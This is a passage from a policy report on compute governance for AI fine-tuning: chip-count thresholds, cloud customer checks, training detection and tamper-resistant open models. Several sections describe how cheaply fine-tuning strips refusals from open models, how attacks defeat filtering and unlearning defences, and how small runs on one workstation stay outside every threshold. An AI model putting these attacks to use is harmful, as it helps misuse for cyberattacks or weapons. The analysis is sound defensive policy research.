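Chips are easier to count than operations, because sellers and data centres keep records of hardware, while a private training run may leave no record. Several rules and proposals therefore limit the combined speed of a group of chips. The limits range from the speed of 16 H100s in a proposed treaty to that of about 100,000 in a US order that is no longer in force. The example run needs one GPU with offloading and fifteen with the standard method, so all these limits would miss it either way.

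### The US remote-access rule

Until November 2026, US export controls covered sales of advanced chips but not the rental of their computing power. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a 2009 opinion by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. BIS said its rules didn't cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and repeated that view in 2014.

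A Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an Nvidia chip could rent one in another country. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, Megaspeed International used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres in Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers companies whose parent company is headquartered in one of these places. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for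 a significant volume as 12,000,000 TPP.

TPP, or total processing performance, is the measure of speed that US export controls use. It multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

990 × 16 = 15,840 TPP

The same chip handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast, which gives the same result. The threshold therefore corresponds to:

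12,000,000 / 15,840 ≈ 758 H100s

The rule counts the computing power that a data centre provides to the listed companies, not the size of the data centre. It adds up the computing power of linked data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. A data centre that already has its chips needs a licence when it starts providing this much computing power to the listed companies. Data centres that were already doing so have until mid-February 2027 to get one.

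### What the rule is for

The Bureau wants to stop foreign companies from using American chips to train and run advanced models that could support military or intelligence work, such as weapons development and cyber-espionage. The rule calls these "SI" models, for "super intelligence", because a recent executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the label isn't limited to AI that surpasses humans.

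According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule brings controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. The Bureau exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what online shops and social media companies show people, because it doesn't consider them the same kind of threat.

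The threshold fits the aim of catching large projects. About 760 GPUs, each performing 250 trillion operations per second, could complete Kimi K2's pre-training (3 × 10^24 FLOP) in six months. The example run uses one GPU, or 0.13% of the threshold. If 758 GPUs could share that run without losing any time, they would finish it in under two minutes.

Because TPP measures speed, the threshold doesn't depend on how much training a customer does. A Chinese company with access to 1,000 H100s for one hour would appear to exceed it, although the chips would perform only about 9 × 10^20 FLOP in that time, enough for 42 example runs. The rule could therefore cover a fine-tuning job, but only because the customer had access to so many chips.

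The threshold may still change, because the rule is interim and the Bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the way the rule adds up computing power as key issues for the industry to raise.

A second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a higher risk that someone will divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. This part can affect someone who wants only a few chips, but it applies regardless of what they train.

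### Controls on single chips

The remote-access rule applies only to chips on the US control list, whose thresholds apply to each chip individually. The version the Bureau issued in October 2023 placed the strictest controls on chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and on some slower chips with high computing power per unit of area. An H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold.

Consumer cards are a harder case because people can use them for both games and AI. The 2023 rules were more lenient with chips that weren't designed or marketed for data centres, and generally didn't control those below 4,800 TPP. The RTX 4090, a gaming card, has a TPP of about 5,300, so the rules covered it, but exporters could in some cases notify the Bureau in advance instead of applying for a licence.

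TPP does not measure memory, which often determines whether someone can fine-tune a large model. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. The example model needs 147 gigabytes for its 16-bit weights and adapters, which would nearly fit on one H200 but would take two H100s.

Some export criteria do cover memory. The control list has a separate entry for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in data-centre GPUs, when it is sold on its own. The limit for that entry is based on how much data the memory can transfer per second per unit of area. Morrison Foerster notes that the remote-access rule leaves this entry out. In January 2026, the Bureau also began reviewing sales to China case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, with a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second,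 meets both conditions.

These criteria measure memory bandwidth, which is how fast a chip can read its memory, rather than capacity, which is how many gigabytes it has. Bandwidth matters most when a model is generating text, because the chip rereads the weights for every new token. A training step processes thousands of tokens each time the chip reads the weights, so training depends less on bandwidth and more on capacity. None of these criteria would identify which chips can hold a 72-billion-parameter model.

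### Executive Order 14110's cluster threshold

President Biden's 2023 order set a threshold for computing clusters as well as for training runs. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster had to report its location and total computing power to the government. The threshold applied to machines in a single data centre with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second.

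At the H100's 16-bit speed, that is about 101,000 chips:

10^20 / (990 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000

Reaching the threshold would take about half as many chips at 8-bit speed, and the order didn't specify which speed to use. The 20,000-chip Amazon cluster that Sastry and colleagues use as an example would have been too small at either speed.

The order set one threshold for clusters and another, 10^26 operations, for training runs. A cluster at the first threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, could reach the second in less than 12 days. The cluster threshold was therefore a way to find the few places where someone could train a frontier model quickly.

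### A proposed treaty with much lower limits

The lowest limits come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation behind *The Closing Window*. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (November 2025) drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and want to prevent anyone from building it until researchers know how to make it safe.

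The treaty would require governments to keep every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared and monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is 15,840 TPP, so the limit is 253,440 TPP, about 1/47 of the threshold in the US remote-access rule. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to work together. Three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building would be a covered cluster.

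Consumer cards count too, because the draft's definition of AI chips includes hardware that wasn't made for AI but works well for it. Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B on a workstation with four RTX 4090s, which together have about 21,000 TPP, or 1.3 H100-equivalents.

The treaty would also limit the operations in a training run:

| Training run | Treatment under the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |
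| Above 10^22 FLOP | Inspectors must approve the run, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Any training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |

Post-training is any training after a model's pre-training, so it includes fine-tuning. Any further training of a model that existed before the treaty would also count.

### Why the limits are where they are

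Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training, so they limit operations instead. As far as they know, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP have so far been harmless. They set the ban at 10^24 FLOP to leave a margin below the level they expect to be dangerous, partly to allow for better algorithms.

The separate limit for post-training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues consider it impossible to stop people from using these models but possible to prevent large modifications.

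The cluster limit is meant to support the limits on operations. Using 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, 16 H100s would need an estimated one week to perform 10^22 FLOP and about two years to perform 10^24. The limit also affects few ordinary people, because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and few individuals owned that many.

The difficulty of enforcement is another reason not to lower the threshold. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Governments would have to use sales records, mandatory reporting and whistleblowers to find small clusters. Even the limit of 16 would be hard to enforce, but Scher and colleagues say it may have to fall to 8.

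### Are the treaty's limits too low?

Critics could object that the treaty would ban training that is now routine. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2 and Apertus all took more than 10^24 FLOP to train. Motif 3, at about 9.9 × 10^23, would be just under the ban's threshold but would need approval from inspectors. Most of these models are behind the frontier, and their developers would no longer be able to build anything similar.

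Scher and colleagues acknowledge that some existing models exceed the limit and that the treaty would mean giving up some of AI's benefits. They argue that if nobody knows where the danger begins, setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They also point out that earlier arms-control treaties set limits below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, required the major naval powers to scrap dozens of warships. The AI treaty's technical body could allow exceptions for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

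Whether this reply is convincing depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the treaty. Someone who thinks the chance is far smaller, or that models trained with 10^25 FLOP have already proved safe enough, has little reason to accept a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

Better algorithms would also force the limits down over time, as Barnett argues. If algorithms improve by the factor of three per year that Scher and colleagues cite, the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored would shrink from 16 H100s to a single chip in about two and a half years. They doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try. This is one reason the treaty would also ban research into better algorithms.

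### What the treaty would do about fine-tuning

The treaty's limit on fine-tuning is much stricter than the EU's one-third rule, which allows 26 times as much compute for the 72-billion-parameter model. For that model, the treaty's limit of 10^23 FLOP is about 1.3% of the original training compute, enough for full fine-tuning on about 230 billion tokens. The treaty would also require inspectors' approval for any fine-tuning above about 0.13% of the original compute, which covers most of the 0.1% to 1% range in Pistillo and Villalobos's exceptional case.

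The draft treaty would not cover the example run. It defines FLOP by the number of operations done, which seems to include recomputed ones, unlike the Commission's count. With a checkpoint at every layer, the example run would then count as 2.88 × 10^19 FLOP, about 1/350 of the level at which monitoring starts. Using numbers with fewer bits wouldn't reduce the count, because the treaty uses the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

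Scher and colleagues argue that training on 16 H100s or fewer probably poses little risk. Their evidence is about models trained from scratch with about 10^22 FLOP, so it doesn't apply to someone who starts with a much stronger model. In the example run, the model's abilities come almost entirely from its original pre-training, which wouldn't count toward the treaty's limit for new runs or its cluster limit when someone fine-tunes the model.

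This may not matter much for the treaty's main purpose, because a day of fine-tuning is very unlikely to turn an existing open model into a superintelligence. It matters more for misuse, such as weakening a model's refusals to help with cyberattacks.

### When memory savings make a difference

How the developer saves memory doesn't affect whether chip-count thresholds catch fine-tuning of the example model, but it does for larger models. The table below shows how many 80-gigabyte H100s are needed to hold the training state for full fine-tuning at the standard 16 bytes per parameter, excluding activations.

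| Model | H100s needed | Total TPP | Above the treaty's cluster limit? | Above 12,000,000 TPP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15 | 0.24 million | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 135 | 2.1 million | Yes | No |
| Ergo | 220 | 3.5 million | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3 | 560 | 8.9 million | Yes | No |

Even full fine-tuning of the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 would need fewer chips than the US threshold of 758 H100s, though activations would bring it closer. Memory savings therefore make little difference to the remote-access rule. A company might exceed the threshold to finish sooner, but it wouldn't need to do so to fit the model in memory.

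Under the treaty's limit, fully fine-tuning any of the three largest models with the standard method would take so much memory that governments would have to monitor the cluster, even if the run itself used too few operations to need approval. Inspectors would at least know that the cluster existed. Adapters, quantization and offloading reduce the memory needed, so the number of chips no longer shows how large a model someone is training.

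If the treaty's technical body lowered the limit to 8 H100-equivalents, memory savings would also determine whether the example run used a covered cluster. The standard method's fifteen H100s would be covered, but the offloaded version's single GPU would not, even though both runs would train the same model on the same text.

### Counting accelerator memory as well

Scher and colleagues considered other ways to measure a cluster. They recognise that high-bandwidth memory is important in training but think it matters less than operations per second. That is reasonable for pre-training, but memory usually matters more for fine-tuning a large model.

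*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a later paper by another MIRI researcher, recommends registering clusters that exceed a limit on computing speed, accelerator memory or both. For comparison, the 16 H100s in the draft treaty have a total of 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory.

A memory limit would better indicate how large a model a cluster can train in the ordinary way. It would also treat the H100 and the H200 differently, which TPP doesn't. But a limit of 1,280 gigabytes would still miss the example run, because the fifteen H100s used in the standard method have 1,200 gigabytes in total.

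It would also count only the memory attached to the accelerators, so it would leave out any training state that a developer has offloaded to the computer's ordinary memory. The training state in Yuan and colleagues' run on one H200 took up at least 864 gigabytes, but a register of accelerator memory would record only 141.

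## Can cloud customer checks catch fine-tuning?

A register of chips shows where hardware is, but not who is using it. Cloud companies know more about their customers, because each one needs an account and a way to pay, and is billed for every hour of GPU time. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules would build on these records by requiring cloud companies to verify their customers' identities and report the heaviest users. The main proposals would require reports only at the scale of a frontier model, so the example run would not be reported. Some would still require the cloud company to record the customer's name, and a company that sells fine-tuning as a service could see far more than a name.

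### What a customer check involves

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules come from banking. US banks must identify their customers and the people who ultimately own or control them, check risky customers more closely, and report suspicious activity. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes similar duties for companies that rent out AI chips.

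A company renting enough computing power would have to give its name, proof of incorporation, address, directors and tax number. It would also have to give the names, dates of birth, home addresses and identity document numbers of its key staff and beneficial owners (anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it). The provider would compare these details with government registries.

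The customer would also describe in general terms what the computing power was for. The provider would watch for usage that didn't match this description, such as signs of training from a customer who had said they would only run a finished model. It would report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government, for example because they were on a sanctions list or the source of their money was unclear.

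These checks would apply only to customers using about as much computing power as GPT-4's training, which cost an estimated $50 million. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they can calculate a customer's total operations by multiplying chip-hours by the chip's speed. Egan and Heim suggest warning customers at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cutting off those who reach it without completing the checks. They expect few borderline cases, because most customers use far less or far more than the threshold.

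They considered requiring checks on all AI development but rejected the idea because they thought it would collect too much information to be useful and would burden the industry. They acknowledge that some models that need little computing power already raise concerns about chemical weapons or cyberattacks, but leave those risks to other safeguards, such as intelligence monitoring of known threats.

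Banking also shows that a legal duty may achieve little unless regulators enforce it. US banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reports rose sharply. Ansari considers KYC technically straightforward for a single cloud company but rates it near-term rather than ready to deploy, because companies would have to coordinate their checks.

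### The US rule that never took effect

The US government has been working on cloud customer checks since January 2021, when President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules for verifying customers' identities as a defence against foreign hackers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 extended this work to AI training in October 2023. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) reports that the department had to propose rules making US cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The initial definition of such models included every model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

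The US Department of Commerce published its proposal on 29 January 2024. The rule would have required US cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report large AI training runs (Arnold & Porter, *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification*, 2024). It would also have allowed the department to restrict customers from certain countries.

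Under the proposal, a foreigner renting one GPU for a day to do the example run would have had to prove who they were, because identity checks applied regardless of how much computing power a customer used. The run would not have required a training report, because it is millions of times too small. Neither requirement would have applied to an American customer.

The public could comment until 29 April 2024, according to the National Law Review. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the definition of a covered service had no coherent scope, that the standards for checking customers were too vague, and that the rule did not reflect who in the market actually has access to customer information.

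Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which seems to have removed the basis for the training reports. The identity checks are based on Trump's own 2021 order, which the White House (2025) cited two months later when it extended the national emergency behind that order. Even so, AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. The entry's summary is based on a March 2025 copy of the document, and the department doesn't appear to have finished the rule since.

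Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a milder proposal, the Cloud Security Act, on 26 June 2026. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports that the bill would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

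US cloud companies still seem to have no general duty to verify who rents a GPU. However, the remote-access licence rule that Morrison Foerster describes gives data centres a reason to find out where their largest customers are based.

### What a cloud company can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on how cloud companies could help regulate AI, sets out what they know about their customers:

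| Information | Examples | Do cloud companies have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, payment card, internet address | Yes, but it may be false |
| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, and it is very hard to falsify |
| Measurements of a cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes |
| Measurements of each machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some companies |
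| The work itself | Code, training data, settings | Usually not |

A cloud provider can calculate an upper limit on the operations a customer has performed from billing records alone. One H100 running for 24 hours at its peak 16-bit speed performs at most 8.5 × 10^19 operations, so a customer billed for only that much use hasn't pre-trained a frontier model with it.

The other measurements help show what kind of work a large customer is doing. Frontier training keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy for weeks, with heavy traffic between them and little to the outside world. A fine-tuning job on one GPU lasts about a day and has no traffic between machines, which is also true of many other jobs.

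Cloud companies can't normally look at customers' code or data, and some sell "confidential computing", which makes this technically impossible. They can ask customers what they are doing, but Egan and Heim acknowledge that the answers are hard to verify.

### How well can software recognise training?

Software can try to identify a computing job from measurements alone. Ansari reports that such software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy when nobody is trying to hide anything, but the experiment behind that figure tested something narrower.

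Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, used records of 3,430 jobs from a computing centre at MIT. The records included seven measurements over time for each GPU, including temperature, power use and memory use. Their software summarised these measurements to identify which neural network each job was using. It was right slightly more than 95% of the time, compared with 90% for an earlier method.

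Every job in the test involved deep learning, so the result doesn't show how well the software would distinguish AI training from a climate simulation or video rendering. The figure may also somewhat overstate the software's performance. Many jobs used several GPUs, and the researchers appear to have divided the data by GPU rather than by job, so data from different GPUs in the same job could have been used to both train and test the software.

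*Governing Through the Cloud* adds that commercial clouds have more varied hardware and software than such experiments, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high if mistakes trigger reports to a regulator. More recent software, described in Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It wrongly flagged about 3% of other jobs and performed worse on deliberately disguised work.

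The main problem with small runs is that training a model is usually harmless, and better accuracy wouldn't solve that. If two customers fine-tune the same model on the same amount of text, one to teach it medical vocabulary and the other to weaken its refusals, their GPUs will draw about the same power and use about the same memory. To tell the two runs apart, the provider would have to see the data or test the finished model.

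### The example run on a rented GPU

The example run takes 24 GPU-hours. Rental prices vary between companies and change often, but at $2 to $5 an hour for a data-centre GPU, the run costs $48 to $120. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 1.5 × 10^25 operations cost at least $15 million. At that rate, the example run would cost a minimum of about $22, so the assumed prices are probably not too low.

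Saving memory hardly changes this bill. Seven H200s sharing the job would use about as many GPU-hours as one. A customer who wants to offload the training state may also have to rent more than one GPU to get enough host memory. Cloud companies often divide an eight-GPU server into equal slices, so each slice of a server with 2 terabytes of memory has 250 gigabytes, far less than the 864 the example needs. Four slices would be enough, and their four GPUs would finish the job in about six hours, so the customer would again pay for about 24 GPU-hours. A single slice would be enough if the customer used adapters and 4-bit weights.

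A KYC threshold measured in chip-hours therefore works much like a compute threshold, and memory-saving techniques don't help anyone stay under it. The example run stays under it because the run is so small. *Governing Through the Cloud* estimates that a run of 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, or 130 million GPU-hours. If the first of Egan and Heim's warnings were set at half that amount, a customer would have to repeat the example run about 2.7 million times to reach it.

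Heim and Egan also recommend monitoring usage below the threshold, but only in aggregate. Every six months, cloud companies would tell the government how much computing power they had supplied to each region. This could reveal a sudden rise in demand from one country, but a single day's use of one GPU would be too small to notice.

### What would a lower threshold cost?

A threshold of 24 GPU-hours would cover the example run, along with almost everyone who regularly rents a data-centre GPU. Nobody publishes a count of these customers, so any figure is a guess. Suppose cloud companies worldwide rent out a million such GPUs, and 5% of that capacity goes to small customers who each use 1,000 GPU-hours a year:

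1,000,000 × 5% × 8,760 hours / 1,000 hours = 438,000 customers

There would be more than four million small customers if they used only 100 hours each on average, or about 88,000 if they took only 1% of the capacity. By comparison, Egan and Heim expected their threshold to capture only a handful of models in 2023.

Customer checks would be affordable in total but expensive for each customer. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, or about $120 per US resident. That spending covers much more than identity checks, so $120 is probably a high estimate for checking a cloud customer. At that rate, checking 438,000 customers would cost about $53 million a year, and the added $120 could double the price of a job like the example run.

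The loss of privacy would be greater, because cloud companies would hold identity documents and statements of purpose from hundreds of thousands of students, researchers and small businesses, nearly all of them doing nothing wrong. The statements would reveal unpublished research and business plans, yet someone planning a cyberattack could give a harmless reason. Reviewing all the statements would take many staff, who would have little evidence to check them against, since the hardware measurements look the same for harmless and harmful fine-tuning.

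A basic identity check is easier to defend. Cloud companies already collect names and payment details, and some ask for identity documents. Egan and Heim suggest combining light checks for everyone with thorough ones above their threshold. The light checks wouldn't stop the example run or reveal that it was fine-tuning. But if investigators traced a harmful model to a particular machine, they could find out who had rented it. Whether that justifies identifying every customer depends on how often investigators could trace a model this way, and a finished model doesn't normally include a record of where it was trained.

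### Fine-tuning as a service

Some companies sell training as a service rather than renting out machines. Thinking Machines, whose experiments compared adapters with full fine-tuning, sells Tinker. Fireworks AI offers a similar service for Kimi K3, the open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. That service was in private preview when the company published *Make Kimi K3 Yours*.

The customer's program runs on the customer's own computer and tells Fireworks, for example, to compute gradients for a batch of text, update the adapter or generate an answer. Fireworks carries out these instructions on a pool of GPUs that many customers share. One copy of the frozen weights stays in memory for all customers, and each customer trains a separate adapter that takes up only megabytes. Customers pay by the token, so they don't need to reserve GPUs.

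A small reinforcement learning run, with about 20 updates and 860,000 training tokens, costs $65, according to Fireworks AI. In one demonstration, K3 had to combine a few given numbers to reach a target, and its score rose from about 80% of the maximum to nearly perfect after about ten updates. At the same price per token, 50 million tokens would cost about $3,800. A run that only imitates examples would probably cost less, because the model wouldn't have to write practice answers.

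Hosted fine-tuning services make adapting the best open models easier than offloading does. Offloading K3 could require tens of thousands of dollars' worth of host memory, while a customer of a hosted service needs only an ordinary computer and an account.

The customer also gives up some privacy. A company that rents out cloud machines usually can't see what happens on them, but a fine-tuning service has to process the training text. It knows which model the customer is training and on how many tokens, which is enough to calculate the number of training operations without estimating it from chip-hours. It also stores the adapter. In reinforcement learning, it generates the model's answers too, although the customer may keep the program that scores them.

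Such a company could therefore look for harm that hardware measurements can't show. It could scan training text for examples of a model agreeing to dangerous requests, or test whether the finished adapter had weakened the model's refusals. Neither check would be perfect. A security firm might use real attacks to train a model to detect them, and its data could look much like an attacker's. Contracts and privacy law may also limit how much customer data the company can inspect.

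It isn't clear that the 2024 proposal would have covered these services. The proposed rule applied to infrastructure as a service, which an article on JD Supra describes as letting customers run software and store data on rented servers. Customers of a hosted fine-tuning service mostly run their software on their own computers and call functions the company has defined, so the company could argue that it sells something else. If the company rents its GPUs from a larger cloud, that cloud's checks would identify the company but not necessarily its customers. Egan and Heim's list of checks includes details of anyone who sublets computing power, but only above their threshold.

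The compute thresholds in force don't cover these customers either. For now, the main safeguard against misuse is the company's own terms of service. Requiring hosted services to test adapters for weakened refusals would be more useful than lowering the chip-hour threshold, because it would target the change that matters without requiring every customer to explain their plans.

### Hardware that nobody rents

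None of these checks applies to someone who owns the hardware. Ansari notes that cloud records don't cover computers on a user's own premises. Egan and Heim suggest that their scheme could extend to companies that use their own chips, but only if they have enough chips to exceed the threshold.

Memory savings weaken customer checks. Few individuals own enough GPUs to do the example run with standard methods, so most people would have to rent them and leave a billing record. With offloading or adapters, a single workstation is enough. Cloud companies can't report people who train on their own workstations, so stricter checks on small rentals would mostly affect people who can't afford a workstation or would rather not buy one.

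## What else could oversight be tied to?

Someone who fine-tunes an open model on their own GPU stays far below the compute and chip-count thresholds and leaves no billing record with a cloud company. Oversight could instead be tied to a developer's decision whether to publish a model's weights, to attempts to do harm with the modified model, to the company behind the model, or to the chip itself. To help with this case, an alternative has to either detect when someone modifies a strong open model on one GPU or make the modification harmless.

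### The decision to publish the weights

Before a developer publishes the weights of a strong open model, a regulator has one known organisation to deal with instead of thousands of unknown people. A law could require the developer to fine-tune the model as an attacker would, test the fine-tuned version, and keep the original weights private if that version was too dangerous. OpenAI voluntarily did the fine-tuning and testing in its worst-case study of GPT-OSS-120B.

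A hundred test runs the size of the example run would take about 0.03% of the operations used to pre-train the 72-billion-parameter model. Paying the experts who design the tests and judge the results would probably cost more than the GPU time.

Acting before release matters because, according to Barnett, releasing a catastrophically dangerous model is almost impossible to reverse. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk, and a government might be unable to prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. Barnett applies the same reasoning to such models when they stay private, and would rather governments prevented anyone from training them.

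The main objection to holding weights back is that people would lose the benefits of open models. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, credit open models with benefits for transparency, research and the distribution of power. Researchers who study whether safeguards survive fine-tuning need weights to experiment on. Without open models, many businesses would also depend on the prices and terms of a few suppliers.

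A national law also can't stop developers in other countries from releasing their models. If the United States had blocked the release of Ergo, the best American open model, an attacker could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 84 days closer to the closed frontier. A release rule is therefore most effective when the model it restricts is well ahead of other open models, or when the main countries agree on the rule.

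Tests before release can also go out of date. Fine-tuning methods improve while the published weights stay available, so a model that passes this year may be more dangerous when someone fine-tunes it with next year's methods. A developer can give others time to prepare by offering the model through a hosted service first and publishing the weights some months later, but this doesn't help with models whose weights are already public.

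### Models that resist fine-tuning

Publishing weights would be safer if fine-tuning couldn't bring out dangerous abilities. Most attempts to prevent this train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests or forget dangerous knowledge. *TamperBench* (2026), a standard set of tests for such defences, found that current ones largely fail. When other researchers attacked them, the best defences lasted only several hundred training steps, though papers often report thousands or tens of thousands. At about 33,000 tokens per step, 300 steps on the 72-billion-parameter model would take the example GPU less than five hours.

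O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep models from learning, from the start, biology that might help someone make a weapon. They filtered text about it out of the training data and pre-trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. To find the text, they used a language model to list key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject, then searched the training data for those terms. In the strictest version, they removed every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8% of the pre-training documents. In a milder version, they ran a small classifier on the flagged documents from the last part of training and restored those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the total computing power.

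The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. They did as well as an unfiltered model in unrelated subjects. By the rule of six, the attack took:

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP

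That is a little over half of the example run, or about 14 hours on one GPU at 250 trillion operations per second. The real attacks took about 17 hours on two H200s, which would cost $68 to $170 at $2 to $5 per GPU-hour.

The same attack takes more computation on a larger model. If a 72-billion-parameter model resisted 300 million tokens equally well, the example run's 50 million would not be enough, and an attacker would need the GPU for more than six days. That would be inconvenient but hardly prohibitive. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens isn't very much, because anyone who can run 100 steps can easily run thousands more.

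They think suitable training text may be harder to get than GPU time. The test and dataset used in the attack cost more than $200,000 to make, according to their creators, which is over a thousand times the GPU bill. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on data and would also need expert help. AI models that can find and write such text may reduce that cost.

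Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information supplied in a prompt. When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it answered well, so someone with the right documents could get around the filtering. That person could also read the documents without the model. A defence called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, helped with this problem, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together.

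Filtering training data also seems to work for specialised knowledge but not for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues note that removing toxic text hasn't reliably made models harder to turn toxic. Filtering therefore wouldn't stop someone from weakening a model's refusals, although the model would then know less about dangerous topics. Cyberattacks are probably harder to filter for than biology, because many of the skills they require are also needed for ordinary programming.

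### Have later defences done better?

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was only about 1/30. The effect grew with model size, and the filtered models resisted fine-tuning about ten times as well as models treated with a leading method for making a trained model forget.

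Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary pre-training steps, their system took one step in the opposite direction on medical text, making the model worse at predicting it. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers were needed to return the model to the level of an unfiltered one. A model with about a billion parameters needed 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage over filtering rose from 3-fold to 20-fold as the models grew from 113 million parameters to a billion.

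The total compute was still tiny. Training a billion-parameter model on 2.09 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10^16 FLOP, or 52 seconds at the example GPU's speed. This is compatible with the much longer resistance in *Deep Ignorance* because the two teams measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when the model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one, but it may still have been worse at answering medical questions. After a longer attack, their suppressed model was still worse at medical questions than the filtered one.

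In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) found that the advantage of the *Deep Ignorance* models could disappear after a change that took little compute and left their answers the same. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will be slow to relearn something just because they kept it out of the training data.

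These methods may still make an attacker's job harder, and they are the only ones considered here that build protection into the weights. The main objection is that the protection may not last long enough to matter. It also makes a model less useful for legitimate work in the filtered subject, such as vaccine research. And because the protection has to be in place before release, an attacker can choose a model whose developer didn't filter.

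### Rules for companies

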